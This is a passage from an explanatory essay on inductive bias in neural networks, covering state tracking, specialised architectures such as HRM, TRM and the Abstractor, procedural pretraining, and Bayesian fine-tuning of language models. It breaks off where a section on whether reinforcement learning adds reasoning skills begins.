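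So the argument depends mostly on the second premise. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three defenses of it. One is that the world as a whole is simple. They find this claim too strong to accept in such a general form, and the success of machine learning can't be used as evidence for it if the claim is meant to explain that success. Another is that people make data simple through the way they collect, classify and clean it. This is plausible for curated datasets, but less so for internet text, which people do little more than gather.

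The remaining defence, and probably the best, is to make the claim separately for each domain. Batterman and Woodward, for instance, argue that photographs have specific statistical patterns, including correlations among many pixels, which deep networks are well suited to exploit. Researchers can test such a claim by measuring the data. This approach also allows for exceptions, such as the algorithmic tasks on which Teney and colleagues got better results by weakening the usual bias. But it justifies relying on a bias only where the patterns hold, so a bias's fit to English text is little reason to rely on it for a puzzle unlike anything in that text.

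## Do reasoning tasks need their own architecture?

One way to get a bias that suits arithmetic or grid puzzles might be to change the architecture. The argument for specialised designs goes roughly like this:

1. Standard transformers learn some simple algorithmic tasks slowly, and they often fail on inputs longer than those in training.
2. Networks whose structure fits such a task learn it from less data or cope with longer inputs.
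3. Reasoning in general depends on the same kinds of computation as these tasks.
4. So a model meant for reasoning should have a suitable structure built in.

The argument against a dedicated architecture is that general models develop the mechanisms they need if their training is large and varied enough. Llama3-70B, for example, developed attention heads that track roles without anyone designing them.

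People who disagree about whether reasoning tasks need their own architecture often mean different things by "need". It could mean that a standard transformer can't learn a task at all, that it requires far more data than another design, or that it learns the task only for the input lengths it was trained on.

### Keeping track of a changing state

State tracking means keeping an up-to-date record of something while a series of changes alters it, such as the position on a chessboard after each move. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, give it a precise definition. The changes $g_1, \dots, g_n$ come from a group, which means that any two of them combine into another one and each has an opposite that undoes it. The model has to output their combined effect:

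$$y = g_1 \circ g_2 \circ \cdots \circ g_n$$

Their main example is adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by $m$. With $m=5$ and the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, so the answer is 0. With $m=2$ the task is parity.

A recurrent network reads one number at a time and can carry forward only its hidden state, so it has good reason to update the total at every step. A transformer can look back at the whole list from any position, and nothing forces it to keep a running total. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the recurrent network's preference for step-by-step updates an "induction bias", by analogy with mathematical induction, in which one repeatable step covers every case. (Despite the name, mathematical induction is a form of deduction, and this bias has nothing to do with induction heads.)

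The researchers looked for the smallest training set from which a model could learn each task almost perfectly in at least one of 15 runs. They compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks, an LSTM and a dense state-space model, which multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current input. These are the numbers of training sequences for parity when the models received only the final answer as feedback:

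| Longest sequence | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Dense state-space model | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |

Feedback on the running totals helped the transformer a great deal, but how much it helped depended on the format. In the chain-of-thought format, the model reads the whole list and then writes out the totals one by one. In the aligned format, it outputs each total as soon as it reads the corresponding number. With $m=5$ and up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed about 1,700 sequences with chain of thought and 2 million in the aligned format. The LSTM needed 68,100 with chain of thought and 80 in the aligned format.

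This makes sense, because a transformer writing out totals can attend to the last total and the next number, which makes every step easy. An LSTM has to recall the whole list from a fixed-size state once it starts writing. Even when each network used the format that worked best for it, the gap between them grew with list length. For lists of up to five numbers, the transformer needed 148 sequences and the LSTM 153, but for lists of up to 20, the LSTM needed about a twentieth as many as the transformer.

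To find out whether practice at one length helps with others, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

Here $N_n$ is the number of sequences a model needs if it trains only on length $n$, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number a single model needs for all lengths up to $L$. If the factor is above 1, training on one length helps the model learn the others; if it is below 1, it interferes.

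With chain of thought and $m=5$, the transformer needed about 30 sequences to learn a single length such as 5 or 10. Nine separate models for lengths 2 to 10 would therefore need roughly 300 sequences, but one model for all nine lengths needed about 1,100. The measured factor, which divides the data needed by separate models by the data needed by one joint model, was 0.28. Recurrent networks had factors well above 1 in the formats that suited them, meaning that one joint model needed less data than separate models. The results were similar for shuffles of five objects, where the order of the changes matters.

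This suggests that transformers learn a separate solution for each length, although the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred this from data requirements and didn't look for the circuits. Tests on longer sequences also support this interpretation. On sequences twice as long as any in training, transformers were practically at chance in every setting, while LSTMs trained in the aligned format were nearly always perfect.

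But recurrence wasn't enough by itself. Both recurrent networks also failed on double-length sequences in the chain-of-thought format, and Mamba, a newer recurrent design, shared little more of what it learned across sequence lengths than the transformer did. The LSTM's trouble recalling a list fits the older finding that classic recurrent networks failed to learn from context where transformers succeeded. Replacing attention with recurrence may improve state tracking but weaken lookup.

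All these models were trained from scratch on a single task. We therefore can't infer from these results how much data a pretrained language model would need, since it might already have learned a reusable update rule from code or arithmetic.

### Tuning a transformer to one task

A less drastic option is to keep the transformer and adjust its parts. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the transformer's nonlinear operations, mainly the GeLU activation in the MLP blocks and the softmax in the attention heads, with learned splines. These are curves made of straight segments that can take almost any shape. In the attention heads, the usual weight $\exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d})$ became $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is the spline, and the weights were still normalized to sum to one.

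The method has two stages:

1. Train eight transformers in parallel, with different random starts but the same splines. Most of the training data adjusts the weights of the individual models. The rest, for example 20%, adjusts only the shared splines, so the splines have to help the models generalise.
2. Freeze the splines, throw away the weights and train a new model from scratch in the normal way.

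The researchers tested optimised splines on eight small algorithmic tasks. One was to find a marker in a list and return whatever followed it, as an induction head does. On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, models with optimised splines learned two to three times as fast as a standard transformer, even when the standard model used its highest stable learning rate. On some tasks, the optimised models also varied much less between random starts and stayed accurate at smaller widths. In nested arithmetic, the standard models fitted the training data perfectly but made mistakes on new cases, and the optimised splines largely fixed this.

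The speed-up excludes the computation used in the first stage, which trains eight models to find the splines. The result shows that better designs exist close to the standard one, but finding them this way may not save any computation.

Longer inputs remained hard. A standard transformer trained to copy strings of 2 to 10 tokens failed completely on longer ones. ALiBi, a position encoding that favours nearby tokens, helped somewhat, and optimised splines improved on it for lengths 16 to 20. However, the researchers had tuned the splines on strings of up to 15 tokens, which were longer than those used to train the model's weights. They don't regard the splines as a complete solution.

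Teney and colleagues trained models on each of eight tasks with splines optimised for a different task. The benefits carried over mostly between closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many combinations did worse than a standard transformer. This is a problem for step 3, because a design that is excellent for one algorithmic task can be bad for another, and "reasoning" covers a much wider range than these eight. A good compromise might still exist, since the researchers never optimised one set of splines for all the tasks together.

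Language gave nearly the opposite result. On simple children's stories, the best optimised designs changed next-token accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points, and by no more than 0.6 points in 10 of the 12 model sizes. The gains were larger for Java and Python code than for English. Splines tuned to one language dataset also worked on others. Nearly all the benefit came from replacing GeLU, while replacing softmax at best made no difference. The standard transformer therefore seems close to a good design for language, at least among designs this method can reach. The models were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may vanish with more data.

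### Attention that copies roles instead of content

The Abstractor, from Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, builds in one particular skill, which is separating the relations between items from the items themselves. An ordinary attention head compares items and then copies their content. With $a_{ij}$ as the attention from item $i$ to item $j$, the two kinds of head output

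$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j \qquad\qquad \text{relational: } \sum_j a_{ij}\, s_j$$

The value $v_j$ describes item $j$, while the symbol $s_j$ only identifies it, in the simplest version by its position. The symbol abstraction heads in Llama3-70B learned to do essentially the same thing without this restriction.

To test the design, the researchers made 48 random objects with a hidden order. A model was given ten of them and had to list their positions in sorted order, so only the relation "comes before" mattered. The Abstractor learned this from far fewer examples than a standard transformer. It also did much better than a nearly identical model that used ordinary attention in place of relational attention, so the advantage probably doesn't come from the extra parts alone. Training first on the same objects in a partly different order helped the Abstractor considerably but didn't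 help the standard transformer.

Most real tasks also depend on content. To solve $5z + 2 = 9$, a model needs the values of the numbers. For mathematics problems, Altabaa and colleagues therefore built a model that uses both the Abstractor and an ordinary encoder. Throughout training, it was more accurate on all five kinds of problem than the models it was compared with, including a standard transformer of about the same size. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) also notes that designers can combine relational attention with ordinary attention.

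These experiments support building relations into small models trained on limited data. Larger models evidently can learn the same separation on their own. How much text they need is unclear, but language models are trained on that text anyway.

### Puzzle solvers that loop

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore lab Sapient published in June 2025, attracted attention by scoring about 40% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters. It uses two small transformers, a fast one for details and a slow one for planning, and its creators compared this hierarchy to the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network and works as follows:

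1. Start with the puzzle $x$, a provisional answer $y$ and a working state $z$.
2. Update $z$ six times, each time using $x$, $y$ and the current $z$.
3. Update $y$ once, using $y$ and $z$.
4. Run steps 2 and 3 three times. This counts as one round of improvement.
5. Do up to 16 rounds. During training, compare $y$ with the correct answer after every round.

One round applies the network 21 times, which amounts to 42 layers, and 16 rounds amount to 672. The model gets the depth of a huge network while having very few weights to fit. The scores below are percentages, and "direct prediction" means answering without refinement:

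| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 |
| TRM without attention | 5M or 19M | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 |

The Sudoku models trained on only 1,000 puzzles and their shuffled copies. In the last row, replacing attention with an MLP that takes the whole grid as input gave the best Sudoku solver but reduced accuracy on mazes from 85.3% to zero.

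In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined which parts of HRM were responsible for its score. On hidden puzzles, HRM got 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The rest of the analysis used public puzzles:

- **Hierarchy.** An ordinary transformer of the same size, in the same training pipeline, came within about 5 points of HRM.
- **Refinement.** Going from one outer loop to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Training with up to 16 loops raised accuracy by more than 15 points even when the model then answered in a single pass.
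- **Other puzzles.** HRM normally trained on examples from 960 puzzles, of which 400 were the test puzzles themselves, without their answers. With only those 400, it still scored 31%, compared with 41%.

So repeated refinement helped a lot and the hierarchy added little. The ordinary transformer in this comparison also had the outer loop, so its good score doesn't show that one pass is enough.

The analysis also showed that HRM receives one input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, rather than all the puzzle's examples together in a prompt. Training on the examples links that code to a rule. This is in-weights learning, so HRM can't be used on a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples. Its score is therefore weak evidence about the best architecture for inferring rules from a prompt.

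Later researchers mostly agree that the hierarchy is unnecessary. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) found that the fast module alone did about as well as the full HRM. But when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged TRM's answer and working state into a single state, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 71.9%.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer a good explanation for this. They used one state $s$ and updated every part of it as a moving average,

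$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,f(s, x)$$

where $f$ is the network and the rate $a$ differs from one part of the state to another. Some parts change completely at each step, while others change slowly, and the model reads its answer only from the slow ones. This version scored 91.2% on Sudoku at the end of training. Without the averaging, it solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only 55% of new ones. The separate answer state in TRM thus seems to have helped mainly by preventing overfitting. It was a useful inductive bias, but probably not because it separated planning from detail.

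A model that repeatedly refines its answer also isn't necessarily reasoning carefully. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM tends to settle on the first stable state it reaches, and that some of these states correspond to wrong solutions.

### A similar score without recursion

mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes an eight-layer transformer with no recursion that matches TRM's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and beats HRM's. Training it from scratch and running it took about an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. TRM needed around three days on four data-centre cards. Like HRM and TRM, the model trains on the examples from the test puzzles, so the scores are reasonably comparable.

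An earlier version, in mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5%. The improvement of more than 16 points came largely from well-known changes, such as modern components, more varied data and eight layers instead of four, and is much larger than the roughly 4-point gap between HRM and TRM. Small differences between architectures are hard to interpret when ordinary engineering affects scores this much.

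The plain transformer still has built-in assumptions. It encodes each cell's position with three coordinates, and when mvakde replaced these with a single position in a line, the score fell to 24%. Removing the embedding that identifies each puzzle had the same effect. A representation that fits grids seems to explain much of the performance that others credited to recursion.

Training separately on each puzzle reduced the score to 20%. ARC Prize had predicted that the same restriction would reduce HRM's score to about 21%, which is what Liao and Gu's method scores when it trains a new network for each puzzle. Two quite different architectures may therefore depend about equally on practice with other puzzles, although nobody has run this test on HRM.

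Other general designs have also done well. In *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained language model on each test puzzle's examples and scored 58% on a private set. They also found that training on code improved puzzle performance more than training on additional language tasks did.

Recursion may still help. The simplified model from Glass and colleagues scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, somewhat above mvakde's transformer, but the two differed in their data, optimizer and position encoding as well as in recursion. A fair test would add a loop to mvakde's transformer and change nothing else.

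### Impossible, inefficient or unreliable?

There is little evidence that reasoning tasks are impossible for transformers. A single pass lacks enough sequential steps, but a model can get more by looping or by writing out intermediate results. The transformer that couldn't learn parity for lengths up to 20 from final answers learned it from about 740 sequences when it wrote out the running totals. Writing out intermediate results doesn't always work. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists three language models from early 2025 that scored zero on the hard Sudokus despite reasoning in text. But mvakde points out that language models have since saturated ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without an architecture specific to those puzzles.

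The case for special architectures is much stronger when data are scarce. The Abstractor, the recurrent networks and the optimised splines all learned suitable tasks from fewer examples or in fewer steps. This matters more to someone with 1,000 puzzles and no pretrained model than to a company that can train on much of the internet, unless the relevant examples are rare there too.

The most serious remaining weakness of standard transformers is that they are unreliable on inputs longer than those they were trained on. In the state-tracking experiments, even the largest training sets left them at chance on sequences twice as long as those in training. Recurrent networks did generalise, but mainly when the feedback matched their step-by-step updates, so their success depended on the form of the training data as well as the architecture.

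Specialised designs can therefore be worthwhile even if no single architecture suits all reasoning. Someone who knows the task in advance can choose a structure that fits it. A general assistant has to do arithmetic, follow stories and solve unfamiliar puzzles with the same weights, so it may be easier to teach it a useful bias through training data than to build that bias into the architecture.

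## Teaching an inductive bias through training data

Training data can give a model an inductive bias because each stage of training starts from the weights produced by the previous stage. Those weights make some rules easier to learn than others, much as a change of architecture would.

Suppose one model trains only on urns whose balls are all the same colour, and another trains on urns with every possible mix of red and blue. Both then see a single red ball from a new urn. If they predict as well as their training allows, the first gives red a probability of 1 on the next draw, while the second follows Laplace's rule and gives it 2/3. Neither has stored an answer for the new urn, but their training leads them to infer different things from the same ball. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes the general case, in which the ideal Bayesian predictor for a family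 of tasks adapts to new tasks from that family faster, on average, than any other predictor.

To show that earlier training data taught a model a bias rather than answers, researchers test it on problems whose answers that data couldn't contain. For example, strings of brackets contain no English, so a model that learns English faster after training on them can't be relying on memorised English sentences.

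### Brackets and sorting before language

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained transformers on the output of simple algorithms before giving them ordinary data. (The random programs that Grau-Moya and colleagues ran on a universal machine are a broader source of such data.) The sequences had at most 128 tokens and came in several kinds, including these:

| Kind of data | Example | What the model has to do |
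|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | ( [ { } ] ) | Close the most recently opened bracket |
| Stack | add 1, add 2, add 3, remove one → 2 1 | Track the contents of a memory |
| Set | 1 2 2 → 1 2 | Remove repeats |
| Sort | 3 1 2 → 1 2 3 | Put the tokens in order |
| Cellular automaton | a row of zeros and ones → the next row | Apply a fixed rule to each cell and its neighbours |

In the first experiments, small two-layer models were trained on one kind of data and then on an algorithmic task. One task listed 30 keys with their values and asked for the value of one key. Models that started from random weights got about 10% right, and models that had first trained on nested brackets got 98%. Closing a bracket and looking up a key both require finding an earlier match, but that similarity can't fully explain the improvement, because brackets that close in any order also require matching and didn't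 help.

The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each training sequence, so it depended on the structure of the data. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, also sharply reduced accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues then trained models on web text, code and informal mathematics. About 2 million procedural tokens, or 0.1–0.3% of the ordinary data, were enough to beat ordinary pretraining on all three. With procedural data, a model could also reach the same loss using 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics. For web text, 2.1 million procedural tokens replaced roughly 295 million ordinary ones. Adding more procedural data didn't always help. The gains persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and after further training on specific tasks.

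### Transplanting the useful parts

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the model that are responsible for the benefit of procedural training. They kept either the attention layers or the MLP blocks from procedural training, reset the rest to random values, and trained the whole model on the new task.

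Keeping only some of the trained weights often worked better than keeping all of them. After training on copying sequences, a model that kept all its weights scored 18.8% on the key lookup task, while one that kept only its attention layers scored 99.0%. The MLP blocks had apparently learned something specific to copying that hurt performance on key lookup. On addition with the digits reversed, however, keeping the MLP blocks worked better than keeping the attention layers.

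The researchers also combined attention layers from a model trained to remove repeats with MLP blocks from one trained on a cellular automaton. The table gives accuracy after further training on each task, in percent, and the first row comes from Jiang and colleagues' later paper:

| Starting weights | Key lookup | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
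| Removing repeats, all weights | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Removing repeats, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Automaton, all weights | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention from one, MLPs from the other | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

The transplant works, at least in tiny models. The combined model's advantage on reversed addition is uncertain, because its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 17 points across runs. The second row also shows that a bias suited to sorting can be worse for arithmetic than no preparation.

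In language, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers accounted for more of the benefit from procedural data on pure code, while MLP blocks accounted for more of it on English. They call the English result intriguing because researchers usually associate MLP blocks with stored facts, which procedural data do not contain.

### Is it worth the computation?

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. It compared models trained with the same total computation but with different shares of it used on synthetic data or code before ordinary text. Training only on ordinary text always gave a language-modelling loss at least as low as starting with synthetic data or code, even when only 100 million tokens of ordinary text were available and the models had to train on them repeatedly.

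*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reported that training first on sequences generated from grids that evolve under randomly chosen rules lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6%. Stern and colleagues also reproduced this gain, getting a 5.4% improvement with the original settings. They then used smaller random numbers to initialise the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. The models with and without synthetic data both improved, but the one without it improved more, and the gap closed. When synthetic training was added to the ordinary text budget instead of replacing part of it, some benefit remained at 50 and 100 million tokens of text but was gone by 1 billion.

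This makes Jiang and colleagues' language results less secure, but it doesn't directly refute them, because their large experiments used different tasks (removing repeats, merging lists and sorting) and a smaller share of synthetic data. The earlier study by Shinnick and Jiang found that shuffled weights kept part of the benefit for language modelling, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the size of the weights and could be obtained with less computation.

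Average prediction error may also miss the benefits of this training. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on stack data and then on web text. Their language-modelling loss was no better than that of ordinary models, and slightly worse at the larger size. But after fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 3.9 points higher on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The gains were mainly on questions where each step needs the previous answer, with no consistent gain on questions that compare separate facts.

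A stack returns the newest item first, and a queue returns the oldest first. Despite this small difference, models trained on queues did worse on these questions than models with no abstract training. Mixing stack data into the web text helped much less than training on it before the web text, and adding it afterwards didn't help at all.

Stern and colleagues found that models forget their synthetic tasks once they train on text. The tasks could still have a lasting effect, since a model could lose the ability to simulate a stack and still have learned language differently because it once had that ability. But the evidence for a lasting effect on reasoning comes from small models and one family of question-answering tests, and Stern and colleagues saw no consistent advantage on their broader benchmarks.

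### Inferring an order from neighbouring pairs

If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, it is natural to conclude that A ranks above C, which psychologists call transitive inference. This inference is valid for height, but not for rock, paper and scissors, where each option beats one and loses to another. A learner that has seen only neighbouring pairs can't tell which kind of relation it has been shown, so its answer about A and C reveals its inductive bias.

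In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave this problem to two-layer transformers with no MLP blocks. Each ranking had seven items, A to G, represented by images of handwritten characters. The researchers trained the models only on neighbouring pairs and tested them on pairs further apart.

- **In-weights learning.** The ranking stayed the same throughout training, and the context contained only irrelevant pairs. The model inferred the order of pairs it had never seen, and did better the further apart they were, as people and animals often do.
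- **In-context learning.** Every sequence had a new ranking, and the context listed all its neighbouring pairs. The model learned to answer questions about those pairs but did not infer the order of the others. It did better on pairs that included A or G, which it could recognise as the ends without any transitive inference.

The in-context learner had formed an induction circuit, which had no matching pair to copy from when the question was about B and E. The same architecture could learn to infer the order from context if its training included questions about distant pairs, so the failure came from the training data rather than the architecture.

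Different prior training also changed the result. Geerts and colleagues trained a model to do linear regression from examples in the context, then tested it on rankings without further training. It now made transitive inferences, again more accurately for distant pairs, and had no clear induction circuit.

A short calculation shows why regression might help. Suppose the model gives each item a score and predicts the difference between two scores. The neighbouring pairs require

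$$s_A - s_B = 1,\quad s_B - s_C = 1,\quad \dots,\quad s_F - s_G = 1$$

The smallest scores that satisfy all six equations are 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. A and C then differ by 2, and A and G by 6. Transitive inference follows from these scores, and distant pairs are easier because their scores differ more. Both this solution and the induction circuit fit the neighbouring pairs perfectly, so the regression training changed which rule the model applied to the same evidence, which is a change of inductive bias in the strict sense.

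### Learning from an ideal guesser

The regression model acquired a useful bias from a task that wasn't designed to teach that bias. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to imitate good induction. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each round, the model was told which flight the user preferred, and it had to infer from these choices what the user cared about.

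There were 624 possible users, few enough to calculate the ideal Bayesian recommendation exactly. An assistant making these ideal recommendations was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The best model without task-specific training, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% after five rounds, and human participants reached 47%. Most models barely improved after the first round.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models in two ways. One set of training conversations showed an assistant that always recommended the correct flight. The other showed the ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes. The table gives the range of final accuracy across the three models, in percent:

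| Task | Original models | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37–38 | 53–62 | 68–76 |
| Hotels | 36–41 | 48–56 | 59–66 |
| Web shopping | 43–59 | 61–66 | 69–73 |

Training on Bayesian guesses, even though some are mistaken, works better than training on correct answers because the guesses depend only on the evidence available so far. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the language model has had no chance to observe, so it is mostly noise for learning inference. With unlimited data, that noise would average out, and correct answers might teach much the same thing.

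The models trained on flights never trained on hotels or shopping. Hotels are a mild test, since the task has the same form with different features. Shopping is a harder test because the products are real, their descriptions are long, and the space of possible preferences is large. Training directly on shopping still worked better than transfer from flights.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the trained models track a user's preferences or only imitate the assistant's choices. The researchers built activation patterns for particular preferences, such as a liking for low prices, and inserted them into the models. They scored how often the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should, so a model that ignored the intervention would score 50%. The model trained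 on Bayesian guesses scored 77%, and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%. This is good evidence that the Bayesian training produced an internal estimate of the user's preferences that the model uses. The estimate is spread over many layers and tokens, and an edit at any single place had no effect.

### Learning from probabilistic programs

Researchers can calculate an ideal assistant for flights, but not for most everyday questions. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore automated the calculation:

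1. A language model invents a scenario, such as a series of matches between players of unknown strength, and some questions about it.
2. A language model translates the scenario into a probabilistic program, which states how likely each outcome is given the unknown quantities.
3. The program works backwards from the observed results to a probability for every possible answer from 0 to 100.
4. A smaller model trains to reproduce that whole distribution, instead of a single answer.

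This produced 14,912 scenarios about sports, healthcare and general topics. The trained versions of Llama 3 8B made smaller errors than the original on sports scenarios whose underlying pattern of evidence was new. A version trained only on sports also improved on healthcare. Surprisingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did worse than the original Llama. However, the "correct" answers come from programs that a language model wrote, so some disagreement may reflect different assumptions. Human judgments are a more independent check, and the original model's estimates explained 51% of the variation in them, compared with 78% for the trained model's.

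Zhang and colleagues also tested calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, the error is 20 points, and the calibration error averages such gaps. Here are some results for Llama 3 8B, before and after training on the programs:

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% → 61.2% | 28.1 → 11.2 points |
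| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 63.6% → 66.8% | 19.6 → 6.4 points |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 54.5% → 58.1% | 28.9 → 9.4 points |
| Qiu and colleagues' flights | 37.8% → 39.3% | 46.7 → 21.8 points |

Calibration improved much more than accuracy. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens all of a model's probabilities by one fitted amount, did about as well as the training on MMLU, with a calibration error of 10.0 points. Combining the two reduced the error to 6.9. Training on only the average answer helped less than training on the full distribution.

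This transfer was limited on the flight task. Llama 3 8B reached 75% accuracy when Qiu and colleagues trained it on flights, but only 39% when they trained it on the programs, close to the 33% expected from guessing. That version's log loss was 1.25, worse than the 1.10 it would have got by giving each flight a probability of one third. The model had become less overconfident, but it had hardly learned to infer a traveller's preferences.

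### A new bias, or more patterns to recombine?

A sceptic could say that this training merely gives the model more patterns to recombine. Nested brackets teach matching, which key lookup also needs. Regression teaches the model to use scores, which ranking requires. Flights and hotels differ mainly in their features. On this view, the models have learned more patterns but are no better at finding rules in general.

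Stack data helped with chains of facts but not with comparisons, and program training barely helped with flights. These narrow gains support the sceptic, because if the methods had taught a general skill of induction, they should have helped with more tasks.

But the stored patterns must be quite abstract to transfer as far as they do. Jiang and colleagues discarded the token embeddings before training on language, so nothing tied to particular symbols could carry over. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) found benefits even in chemistry, and they were larger when there was less labelled data. This is what we would expect from an inductive bias, since preferences matter most when there is little evidence.

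The sceptic also contrasts recombination with a new inductive bias too sharply, because the two are compatible. If a model has two ways of answering, something must still determine which one it uses, and prior training can change that, as it did for the rankings. However, the evidence doesn't establish that training can produce a bias that helps with most unfamiliar problems.

Broader training data might produce an inductive bias. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) mixed randomly generated problems in logic, planning, grammar and algebra into the training data of models with under 100 million parameters. The models became better at predicting correct answers on separate reasoning tests and no worse at predicting ordinary text, although they also trained on more tokens in total. The researchers have not yet tested whether the benefit extends to less formal work, such as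 legal reasoning or judging scientific hypotheses.

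## Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning skills?

A sceptic can object that reinforcement learning, like procedural data, only teaches a model to recombine what it already knows. This objection could mean at least three things. Suppose a model can reverse a list and can also remove duplicates from one.

- **Repeating old solutions.** The model already does both to the same list in 2% of its attempts, and training raises this to 90%. Evidence against this reading would be a problem that the original model practically never solves and the trained model does.
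- **Combining known operations in new ways.** The model could never do both together, and training teaches it to. To show this, researchers need a model that can do each step but not the whole task, and that can do the whole task after training.
- **Never gaining a new operation.** No series of reversals and removals turns 3 1 2 into 1 2 3, so a model limited to those two operations could never learn to sort. To refute this reading, researchers would have to show that a trained model does something it couldn't have built from anything it knew before. That is very hard outside small artificial tasks, because nobody has a full list of a language model's operations.

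Never gaining a new operation may not limit a model much. For example, the seven instructions in Grau-Moya and colleagues' programming language are enough for any computation.

### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or code with test cases. A widely used version, called GRPO, works like this:

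1. The model writes several solutions to one problem, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each solution a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each solution gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

4. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

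If one of eight solutions is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model learns nothing from the problems that are beyond it.

### One attempt or 256

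The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark score is the average over its problems. A base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, might have a 2% chance of solving each problem. After training, it might have a 60% chance on nine problems in ten and no chance on the rest.

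| Attempts ($k$) | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 28% | 73% | 99% |
| Trained model | 54% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 114 attempts. The trained model is still the better choice for a single answer, but the base model is better when there is a reliable checker and enough compute for many attempts.

### The argument that training only sharpens

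Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real models, and Yue and colleagues won a Best Paper Runner-up Award for the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

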